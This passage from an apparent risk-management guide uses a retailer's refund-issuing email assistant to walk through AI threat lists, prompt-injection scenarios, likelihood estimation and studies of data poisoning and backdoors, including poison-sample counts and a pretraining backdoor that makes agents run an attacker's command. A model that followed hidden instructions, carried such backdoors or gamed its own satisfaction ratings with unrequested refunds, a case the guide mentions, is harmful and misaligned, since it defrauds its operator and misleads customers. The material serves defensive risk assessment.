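This format is especially useful for attacks with several steps. MITRE (2026) studied attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without continuous human oversight. MITRE mapped the attacks to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers depend on. In the retailer's case, a thief might send a test email to learn how the assistant responds, plant a hidden instruction and then collect the refund. The unapproved refund is a chokepoint because the thief gains nothing without it.

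OWASP's list for agents is much shorter. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain that the list's compilers designed its entries in response to incidents, and give an example for most of the ten. One example is EchoLeak, an "agent goal hijack" in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a tool for stealing data. OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on language models.

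### Running the assistant through two lists

The OWASP agentic list deals mostly with attacks on agents and Annex B with sources of risk in any AI system, so the two are useful together. The table shows what a team would probably find by reading each list's headings literally.

| Risk scenario | OWASP agentic list | ISO/IEC 23894, Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email triggers refunds for five orders | Found: agent goal hijack, tool misuse | Hinted at: complexity of environment |
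| The payment credential lets the assistant change bank details | Found: identity and privilege abuse | Missed |
| A false note in the document store alters replies to other customers | Found: memory and context poisoning | Missed |
| A polished explanation persuades an employee to approve a false refund | Found: human-agent trust exploitation | Hinted at: lack of transparency |
| The assistant offers unrequested refunds to raise its satisfaction ratings | Found: rogue agents | Hinted at: machine learning |
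| An employee plants a trigger phrase in the training emails | Missed | Found: machine learning |
| Customers with imperfect English get fewer refunds | Missed | Found: machine learning |
| A customer reports a battery fire and no employee sees the email | Missed | Found: level of automation |
| The provider replaces the model and valid claims start to fail | Missed | Found: system life cycle issues |

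The four remaining OWASP entries add only two scenarios. Under "cascading failures", false refunds distort the returns figures and the purchasing software stops ordering a product that sells well. Under "agentic supply chain vulnerabilities", the connector to the payment system is compromised. "Unexpected code execution" does not apply because the assistant can't run code, and "insecure inter-agent communication" will matter only if the retailer adds a second agent. The retailer should record why it excluded these two entries, because a small change to the system could make either one relevant.

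The OWASP list does not cover four of the scenarios, three of which involve no attacker. In the fourth, a dishonest employee tampers with the retailer's own training data, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the supply-chain entry in terms of components poisoned while the agent is running. NIST's taxonomy would cover the fourth scenario, since it has entries for data poisoning and backdoors, but not the other three.

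Annex B has the opposite weakness, because its headings are very broad. An experienced security engineer could fit almost any attack under them, but a team without one might not think of any. For example, only someone who already knows about hidden white text would think of it when reading "Complexity of environment". The OWASP entries are specific enough for a tester to try the same afternoon. For a system like the retailer's, it is sensible to use at least one broad list and one specific list.

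### Starting from the people affected

One scenario appears on neither side of the table. A woman leaves a violent partner but keeps using their shared account. He emails to ask where the latest order went, and the assistant gives him her new address. He has not hijacked the assistant or lied about who he is, and the assistant is meant to answer delivery questions. A privacy heading such as the one in Annex A might prompt someone to think of this case, but they could easily write only "customer data leaks" under it.

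An impact assessment is a better way to find such harms because it starts with the people a system could affect. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is the international guidance on how to conduct one and connect it to an organisation's risk management. ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), a proposal for another standard, describes the subject of ISO/IEC 42005 as the effects of an AI system and its foreseeable applications on individuals and societies.

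The retailer would first list the people the assistant affects. The list should include customers who write in, people who share an account, people who receive gifts, and the employees who handle whatever the assistant passes on. The team would then consider how each group would encounter the assistant, what could go wrong for them, and whether they could put it right. For example, if the assistant wrongly refuses a request by email, a deaf customer who cannot use the telephone line has no easy way to get the decision corrected. Someone returning a dead parent's orders may get a cheerful request for the account holder's confirmation.

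The retailer then writes each harm as a scenario in the usual form. For the shared account, the source is that the assistant treats everyone on an account alike, the event is that it discloses an address, and the consequence is a threat to the woman's safety. The retailer can now estimate the risk and look for a control, such as never disclosing a delivery address by email.

An impact assessment covers only the groups a team thinks of, and the groups it overlooks are often those it knows least about. Consultation helps, but a retailer's customers, for example, are unlikely to know that its training data has been poisoned. Impact assessment therefore works better alongside threat lists than in place of them.

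### Lists record what is already known

Every list was somewhat out of date when it was published. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their taxonomy as a starting point that covers the attacks researchers have studied most and that currently work. They count more than 11,000 papers on attacks and defences published between 2021 and July 2024, far more than any list could cover.

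Formal standards can take years to cover new risks. ISO/IEC 23894 appeared in February 2023, as companies were beginning to try chatbots built on language models. In April 2024, the proposal for another standard noted that ISO/IEC 23894 listed no risk sources for generative AI. ISO's early outline of the new document includes a table of these sources, arranged by life-cycle stage. The table places direct prompt injection under user input and indirect prompt injection under data the system takes in while running. The proposers aimed to publish the document in January 2027. ISO/IEC (2026) still listed it, now called TS 25568, as a committee draft in May 2026.

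Community lists are updated faster. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project phase ending in April added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, which now has a new release every month. But a list built from incidents includes only what somebody noticed and reported. Such a list would include an agent that leaks a company's files, but it would usually omit an assistant that refuses one group of customers slightly more often than another, because no single customer can see the pattern.

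Checking for the known attacks on these lists probably removes a large share of the danger, because an attacker who can rob the retailer with a published trick has little reason to invent a new one. But teams still need to look for risks that aren't on the lists.

The inventory partly solves this problem, because the team can reason from it without knowing the cause of a failure. For example, the assistant has permission to refund any order without approval. A hidden instruction, a backdoor, a faulty update or something nobody has described yet could make it misuse that permission, and the result in each case would be a run of false refunds. The retailer can record this scenario with "cause unknown" as its source and limit the loss by capping refunds. This approach works best for harms that depend on an identifiable permission, and helps less with unfair refusals, where the assistant causes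 harm just by writing a reply.

The other remedy is to repeat the exercise. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. The proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. For the retailer, this means recording in the risk register which edition of each list it used, reading the changes when a new edition comes out, and reviewing the inventory whenever someone gives the assistant a new tool.

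## How likelihood and severity are estimated

Once the retailer has its list of scenarios, it has to decide which ones matter most. Most organisations use a matrix, in which they rate each risk's likelihood from 1 ("rare") to 5 ("almost certain") and its severity from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), then multiply the two. A score of 15 or more might need a director's approval, while a score of 5 or less might need no approval.

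The matrix is quick to use, and it helps people who disagree about a risk see whether they differ on its likelihood or its severity. But its numbers only rank the categories, so multiplying them has no firm meaning. A clumsy reply sent every day scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity. If the team thinks the assistant would rarely give a woman's new address to her violent former partner, that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity. Both risks get a total of 5, and neither is referred to a director. The categories are also very wide. If "rare" means less than once a year, it covers both an event that happens every two years and one that happens every thousand years.

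An organisation can fix some of these problems by defining each likelihood level as a frequency and rating harm to people separately from financial loss. AI systems create further problems that a better scale does not solve.

### Why AI fits the matrix poorly

The retailer has almost no record of past losses to work from, whereas an insurer pricing house fires has decades of claims. This is because few companies have let a language model pay out money for long, and those that lost money had little reason to publish the details. Some harms go unrecorded, such as unfair refusals that customers cannot detect.

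Unlike fires, attackers also adapt to defences. A thief whose email fails will reword it, so last year's frequency of successful attacks is a poor guide to next year's, especially if the retailer has since given the assistant access to anything more valuable.

Testing can make up for some of the missing history, but a measured attack success rate holds only for one version of the model and one set of tests. Suppose a tester sends 500 hostile emails and five produce a refund, a rate of 1%. If the provider then updates the model, the rate may rise or fall, and a more inventive tester might have got 10% from the original version. The risk register should list the model version, the date, the kinds of attack and the number of attempts beside each rate.

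Severity is sometimes easier to estimate than likelihood, because the assistant's permissions limit the harm it can do. A severity estimate for an AI system should multiply the harm per event by the number of events likely before someone stops them, so slow detection makes a risk more severe. The usual mistake is to rate the harm of a single event. A faulty model update affects every email until somebody notices, whereas an employee who misunderstands the returns policy affects only the customers she deals with.

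### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, so the success rate of one attempt understates the danger. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, the chance that at least one email succeeds is about 63%. If a new filter cuts *p* to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10%. But a thief can bring it back to about 63% by sending 1,000 emails, which costs almost nothing.

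A system that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If a tester sends 300 hostile emails and none works, the true success rate could still be 1%, since at that rate all 300 would fail about one time in twenty. A 1% success rate would mean a 63% chance of at least one false refund in the next hundred attempts.

Assuming that attack attempts are independent can make two systems with different risks look the same. For example, two assistants might both pay out on 1% of hostile emails. With the first, any hostile wording works one time in a hundred, because the model's output is partly random. With the second, one wording in a hundred works every time and the rest never do. A thief who picks one wording and sends it a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one payout from the first assistant and a 1% chance from the second. But once somebody finds a wording that works on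 the second assistant, every later attempt with it succeeds, and the finder can sell it. Testers can distinguish the two cases by sending each wording many times and reporting the success rate for each wording as well as the average.

Attackers who learn from their failures raise *p* as they go, so the formula underestimates the likelihood that they succeed. It overestimates that likelihood if the retailer blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails, because *k* then stays small unless the thief keeps opening new accounts. Losses at different companies are not independent either, because thousands of companies may use the same provider's model, and wording that works on one assistant may work on many others the same week. An insurer that covers all of them would be wrong to treat their losses as independent.

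### How OWASP ranked the risks of language models

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of security risks in software built on large language models, shows how far expert opinion and recorded incidents can differ. Earlier editions were based on practitioners' judgement alone, but the 2026 edition, published in early August, also used incident data (OWASP, 2026).

Steve Wilson, the project's founder, described the method in an interview with the software security company ReversingLabs. The ranking's compilers collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. They built classifiers, programs that sort each record by type of risk, and found that 6,639 records had enough detail to sort. The incidents counted for a quarter of the final ranking and a community vote for three-quarters. The project leaders kept more weight on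 the vote because they did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

The ranks below are those that Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists; the examples apply them to the retailer.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Hidden text in an email triggers refunds |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply contains another customer's address |
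| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can refund any order without approval |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A downloaded software component contains hostile code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | An employee plants a trigger phrase in the training emails |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Long, complicated emails run up a huge computing bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a generous returns policy |
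| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | A customer extracts the assistant's instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Document search returns a file that the customer should not see |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Code in a reply runs in an employee's browser |

The vote and the incident record gave broadly similar results for information disclosure and excessive agency. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, according to OWASP, it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

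Averaging the two rankings, with 75% of the weight on the vote and 25% on the record, would probably not have kept prompt injection in first place. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, so its average rank is at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Information disclosure would average 2 if it came second in both. Either the compilers combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin, or they made some allowance for gaps in the record.

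### Why the incident record contains so little prompt injection

OWASP attributes the small number of recorded cases to teams fighting injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. Invicti reports that the compilers call this a "defense effect". The idea is reasonable, since a city with good flood barriers also has few floods but still needs to maintain the barriers.

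Alternatively, practitioners may overrate prompt injection because it is easy to demonstrate at conferences and security specialists think about it every day. Some also have a commercial interest in it. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is …*, notes that Wilson, a leader of the OWASP project, is also chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company. Such interests are a reason to seek other evidence, though they do not make the vote wrong.

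Another problem with the defence effect is that it would keep prompt injection in first place whatever the incident count. Many recorded injections would be taken as evidence of a high risk, and few as evidence that defences are containing a high risk. The defence effect is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's view, reported by ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, more attacks should be succeeding and being recorded. Both claims can hold only if something other than the model prevents most of the damage, such as a limit on what the assistant may do after an attacker has fooled it.

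The way people record and classify incidents may explain part of the gap without either theory. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in named products, so they would probably omit a case in which a thief tricks one retailer's assistant into giving a refund. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes a diagram in which OWASP divides the ten risks into entry points, amplifiers and final impacts. One attack can involve all three, as when an injected instruction gets in, excessive permissions amplify it, and customers' addresses leak. If the victim reports only the leak, a classifier will count the case as information disclosure. About 14% of the incidents (1,075) lacked enough detail to classify. Injections could easily be over-represented among them, since a victim may never learn which email caused the incident.

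Several kinds of data would help to decide between the explanations:

- **Attempts as well as successes.** Companies could pool logs of the injections they blocked. The defence effect predicts many serious attempts and few successes, while the rival explanation predicts few serious attempts.
- **Losses by level of defence.** If the defence effect is large, poorly defended assistants should suffer far more incidents per thousand systems than well-defended ones with similar permissions.
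- **Decoys.** Researchers could put undefended assistants online, connect them to fake payment systems and count how often strangers try to rob them.
- **Full causes.** Investigators could record every step of an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate public dataset of 7,725 cases, already lets one case carry several OWASP categories, though it mixes real events with research demonstrations.

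Until such data exist, it is most likely that the record undercounts prompt injection by an unknown amount. This supports keeping it high on the list but doesn't establish that it belongs at the top. The retailer's own defences matter more than the exact rank. The incident record reflects what happens after companies have protected themselves, so a low count is weak evidence of safety for a retailer that has just connected an unprotected assistant to its payment system.

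Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, whose quarter weight moved it up only two places. Invicti calls its new rank "probably still conservative", because a model's false statement can now trigger a purchase or a change to a computer system instead of just misleading a reader. The incident record may overcount misinformation, since anyone can spot and report a ridiculous answer from a chatbot. Still, security specialists chose the ballot's winners, and misinformation needs no attacker, so a retailer that relied on their vote alone would probably underestimate how often its assistant will be wrong.

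### Structured expert elicitation

A vote like OWASP's ranks risks by concern, but a risk register needs something closer to a number. Structured elicitation is a way to get one from experts without letting the most senior or talkative person decide.

The organiser first writes a question that events could later settle, such as "How many refunds will the assistant pay in the next twelve months because an email instructed it to?" rather than "How likely is prompt injection?" Each expert privately gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and a best estimate. The organiser shows everyone the anonymous answers, the group discusses the differences, and each expert answers again in private. The organiser combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

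Suppose the best estimates in the first round are 40 from a security engineer, 6 from a fraud analyst and 1 from the customer-service manager. In the discussion, they learn that the engineer was counting attempts and the manager was counting only the cases that staff would notice. Their second estimates are 10, 6 and 5, with an average of 7. The estimates converged mainly because of the discussion. In a single meeting with a matrix on the screen, the three might have settled on "possible" without discovering that they were counting different things.

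Experts can agree and still be wrong, particularly about a technology as new as AI. To guard against this, the organiser can include questions with known answers, such as the number of disputed card payments last year, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. However, skill at those questions may not carry over to AI. The retailer should also keep the estimates and compare them with what happens, which few organisations do with their risk matrix ratings.

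### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative model breaks a scenario into steps, estimates each one and multiplies the estimates. Its main advantage is that different steps can use different evidence.

One risk is that the assistant discloses a customer's address to someone who shares the customer's account. Suppose the retailer's logs record 20,000 emails a year asking where an order went. After consulting a domestic-violence charity, the team thinks that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500 of these come from someone the customer is trying to avoid. In tests, the assistant gives the address in 20% to 40% of such cases. The low estimate is 20,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.2, or 0.4 disclosures a year. The high estimate is 20,000 × 1/500 × 0.4, or 16 a year.

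The high figure is forty times the low one. Uncertainty about who is writing accounts for a factor of twenty, and uncertainty about the assistant's behaviour for a factor of two. More testing of the assistant would therefore barely narrow the range, while a review of past complaints might. Even the low figure means a disclosure every two or three years, which is hard to call rare when a person's safety is at stake.

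Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, exaggerates the spread of results because the extremes seldom coincide. Analysts usually run a simulation instead. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to show how often each result occurs.

Researchers use similar models for the misuse of general-purpose AI. To study fraud, for example, they might estimate the number of criminals, the attempts each one makes, the success rate and the loss per success, once with the AI model available and once without it. The difference in total losses is the AI model's contribution to the harm. The success rate is usually the weakest estimate, because researchers have to infer a criminal's chances against real victims from a score on a laboratory test. The final figure can look much more precise than that inference justifies,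 so the assumptions should always appear beside it.

### Vulnerability scores

Software companies have a standard way to rate security flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker could exploit it and what damage would follow. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can use it over the internet without an account. The score describes severity, so a company still has to estimate how likely an attack is.

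CVSS suits flaws that work reliably once an attacker has the right conditions, but a prompt injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Version 4.0 has a field for attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control, which can include attacks that need several tries. The field has only two values, so an injection that works 1% of the time could get the same score as one that works 60% of the time.

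OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill some of these gaps. *OWASP*, an anonymous web profile of the organisation, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 and describes it as an extension of CVSS 4.0. AIVSS accounts for features of AI agents such as their autonomy and access to tools. For example, the same hidden text might fool both an assistant that drafts replies for employees to check and one that pays refunds by itself. The weakness in the model is the same, but the second assistant should get the higher score.

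Scores like these help a security team decide which of fifty flaws to fix first. They are much less useful for bias, because when a system treats customers with imperfect English unfairly, there is no attacker and no single flaw to score.

### Ranking by consequence and autonomy

Sometimes nobody can give a likelihood that colleagues would take seriously. The organisation can then set likelihood aside and rank each function of the system by how bad its failure would be and how much the system does before a person checks it. The retailer's ranking might look like this:

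| Function | Worst plausible consequence | Autonomy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer delivery questions | A violent former partner learns an address | Sends replies alone | Highest |
| Refund orders | A run of false refunds | Pays alone | High |
| Change bank details | A customer's refunds go to a thief | An employee confirms each change | Medium |
| Suggest wording for staff | An awkward letter | An employee edits each draft | Low |

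Answering delivery questions comes first because it could reveal an address, and the retailer cannot undo that disclosure, though it may be able to recover lost money. A team that began by estimating likelihood might never have looked closely at this task, because it sounds like the most harmless one on the list.

OWASP's general advice rests on similar reasoning. As quoted by Invicti, OWASP tells developers to build the surrounding system so that when an attacker fools the model, "nothing important breaks". This in effect treats the likelihood of a successful injection as 100% and focuses on the consequences. For a system that reads email from strangers, that assumption is safer than relying on a success rate from past tests.

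Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to treating autonomy as a danger in itself. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting that agency can make an organisation less secure. This may be true of a system that maintains software, but it hardly applies to the retailer, whose assistant can report a suspicious email without having unlimited power to issue refunds.

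In practice, an assistant's autonomy can differ from what is documented. If an employee confirms two hundred changes of bank details an hour, the assistant is effectively making them alone, so the third row of the table belongs near the top. The method also doesn't account for controls that make a failure less likely but no less severe. To choose between two such controls, the retailer still needs a rough estimate of likelihood, and a range from a careful elicitation is probably the best it will get.

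## Treating data poisoning

Poisoned data can enter the retailer's assistant at several stages, some long before the retailer bought it. Each stage has a different owner, which largely determines who can treat the risk.

| Where poison enters | How it gets there | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns | Someone publishes or edits web pages that the provider collects | The provider |
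| Fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that adapts a model to a task | An employee or contractor adds examples | Whoever does the fine-tuning |
| Human feedback, the ratings that teach a model which answers people prefer | A paid rater marks bad answers as good | The provider |
| Downloaded models | Someone uploads a model that already contains a backdoor | Whoever downloads it, with difficulty |
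| The retrieval store, such as the retailer's document store | Someone adds or edits a document | The retailer |
| An agent's memory, the notes it keeps between conversations | One conversation leaves a false note behind | The retailer |

Many lists count false entries in a document store or a memory as poisoning because they stay in place and affect later conversations, even though the model reads them rather than being trained on them. A planted note that the retailer accepts returns for a year could mislead the assistant until somebody deletes it.

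### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

Some attackers only want to make a model worse. Vassilev and colleagues note that crude versions of this attack, such as putting wrong labels on training examples, may need a large share of the data, and that the damage usually shows in ordinary accuracy figures. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows. They trained language models on text with different shares of poison and compared each one with an otherwise identical clean model. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, roughly followed a power law:

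Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training text, and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers that change with model size and training time. If a model responded smoothly to poison, *a* would normally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured values of *a* were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues propose an explanation, still a hypothesis for real language models, in which *a* is below 2. Small amounts of poison would then be more harmful than the smooth theory predicts. Under both explanations the damage depends on the poisoned share, so a provider can dilute the poison with clean text.

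A backdoor barely changes a model's ordinary behaviour. The 12 poisoned models in *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on fine-tuning data, lost at most one percentage point on standard tests. Attackers can also target certain inputs without a trigger phrase, for instance by making an assistant reject every claim about one brand of kettle. Vassilev and colleagues describe these targeted attacks as notoriously hard to defend against.

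### The 250-document study

Most discussions of poisoning now start from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each size normally got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

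The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The team gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its output. An increase of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

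Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In one, the team continued training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

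Few attackers would bother to plant a backdoor that only produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor survives the realistic further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also did not test defences or more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action. They trained no model above 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger ones. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes cautiously that poisoning attacks "may be easier than previously believed".

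### What later experiments found

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could plant a harmful action that survives further training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to make the model run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that types commands into a computer. They gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one try produced the command.

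The attack succeeded against the largest agent on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. For the smallest agent, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Models trained without poison never produced the command. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% after pretraining, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

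These results settle one of the questions from 2025 by showing that a backdoor from pretraining can survive clean further training and make an agent act. They do not show that 250 documents would be enough, because a share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents in this experiment. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% in the matching run at the full dose. The lower figure comes from a single training run. All three models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their share.

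Attacks on fine-tuning seem to need far less poisoned data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, or 90 examples in a training set of 24,500. The trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. In *PoisonForge*, attacks that poisoned 1% of the data succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, though only in the setting where each model was most vulnerable. Other attacks are much less effective. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) covers one that got the attacker's chosen content into only 4% to 7.4% of answers, even with 10% of the data poisoned.

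Larger models do not appear to be safer. Bowen and colleagues, in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster, although one model family showed the opposite trend. *PoisonForge* found that attack design mattered more than model size.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) got a result that conflicts with the claim that poisoning takes a constant number of examples. They used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden fondness for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples, which was 40% in both sets.

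The two findings probably concern different kinds of behaviour. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on more of it does little to remove the planted response. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so clean examples counteract it. If this is right, a risk team should consider the number of poisoned documents for simple triggered backdoors, and their share of the training data for attacks on a model's opinions or overall quality.

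### What a fixed number does to a likelihood estimate

Before the 2025 study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. At the average document length in that study, 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest. On that assumption, the attacker's work grows with the model, and a risk team could reasonably rate poisoning as less likely for a model trained on more text. If 250 documents are enough at any size, that reasoning fails, because the attacker's work stays the same while a provider training a larger model collects text from more websites that strangers can edit.

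But the figure of 250 documents measures only the effort an attack takes. Before anyone loses money, someone has to attempt the attack, the documents have to get into the training data and past any filter, the backdoor has to survive further training, and the trigger has to reach the retailer's assistant. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, since someone who could get one page included for certain could make that page longer. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, about 0.27% of one common training set, so access may not be a great obstacle either.

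The retailer can better estimate the likelihood of poisoning in its own fine-tuning, which depends on how many people can add to the training set and whether anyone reads what they add. One employee could write 90 false email exchanges in a week, and adding 100,000 honest ones would probably not dilute their effect.

### What the frameworks ask for

The frameworks request most of the available treatments, usually in general terms.

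| Treatment | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Provenance records and signed datasets | ISO/IEC 42001 (data provenance); SP 800-53 (provenance and integrity); AI Act, Article 10 (origin of data) |
| Supplier checks and bills of materials | AI RMF, Govern 6 and Manage 3; ISO/IEC 42001 (suppliers); OWASP's advice on poisoning |
| Filtering | AI Act, Article 15 |
| Access limits on retrieval stores | SP 800-53 (least privilege); OWASP's advice on document search |
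| Backdoor testing | AI RMF, Measure 2.7; AI Act, Article 15 |
| Retraining and rollback | AI RMF, Manage 4.1 (recovery); SP 800-53 (keeping earlier configurations) |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses data poisoning most directly. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. It does not specify how effective a filter or test must be.

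Government guidance on AI data security gives more detail. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including British and Australian ones, advised organisations to record where their data came from, check it for changes and digitally sign trusted versions. Under the UK's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, also from 2025, developers record the web address and collection date of public training data. If someone later reports a poisoned page, a developer can check whether and when it collected that page.

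### Before training: provenance, suppliers and filters

A provenance record shows where a dataset came from, who changed it and when. It usually includes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. A digital signature adds proof of who approved that version. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on public datasets that are only lists of web addresses, in which an attacker buys a lapsed address and puts new content there. If the publisher also supplies hashes of the original pages, the downloader can detect the substitution.

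The case for these measures rests mostly on this kind of reasoning, because it is hard to measure how many attacks signing has prevented. A hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was computed, so it does not detect poison that was already there. Similarly, a dishonest employee with permission to add emails can produce a properly signed poisoned dataset. A strict check also discards web pages that have changed for legitimate reasons.

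A bill of materials for an AI system lists its models, datasets and software components, with their versions and suppliers. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. If a researcher announces that a popular free model contains a backdoor, a retailer with such a list can learn within minutes whether it uses that model. The list is less useful if its entries are vague. For example, a provider that treats its training data as a trade secret may write "public web data", from which a customer can learn almost nothing. Scanning a model file for hostile code is also a useful supplier check, but it does not reveal behaviour stored in the model's weights.

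Filters try to remove poisoned examples from the training data. Some discard examples that look unlike the rest, and others discard an example if adding it makes the model less accurate. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these methods work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. Filters can also discard legitimate but unusual examples, such as complaints in imperfect English.

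If a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who planted 250 has 25 left, well below the 100 that failed in the 2025 study, but one who planted 2,500 still has 250. Having to plant ten times as many documents may deter someone who has to get each page onto a well-guarded website, but it would do little to deter someone who can generate pages automatically. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all poisoned documents, and add that these can read like ordinary prose.

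Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped their attack, even when they told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked or had a different model rewrite every example. The same kinds of defence did stop older attacks. Most of the datasets in this experiment consisted entirely of poisoned examples, which is unusually hard for a filter that looks for examples that differ from the rest. Even so, when a provider says it "filters training data for poisoning", it is worth asking which attacks it tested the filter against.

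### In use: access limits on stores and memories

The retailer has the most control over its document store. It can let only two or three named employees change the returns policy, require a second person to approve each change, and keep customers' notes in a separate store that the assistant does not consult for policy. It can also restrict each note in the assistant's memory to the customer who prompted it and set the note to expire after a month.

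These limits matter because a small amount of text can do damage. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a single poisoned document in a store served several of an attacker's aims, so measuring the poisoned share of the store would be useless. The limits fail if an attacker takes over an authorised employee's account, and they can't cover text the assistant has to accept from outsiders, such as email.

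### After training: looking for backdoors

Some backdoor tests try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that reliably changes the model's behaviour. Others examine the model's internal activity for signs of a hidden rule, or use a second model to question the first at length. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that defences applied after training use the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A customer who reaches the model only through the provider's online service cannot access those internals.

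Researchers designed most of the older methods for image classifiers and fixed triggers. One approach trains a detector on clean and poisoned models, which can require building thousands of models first. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, audits of the finished model sometimes revealed the attack, but they did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

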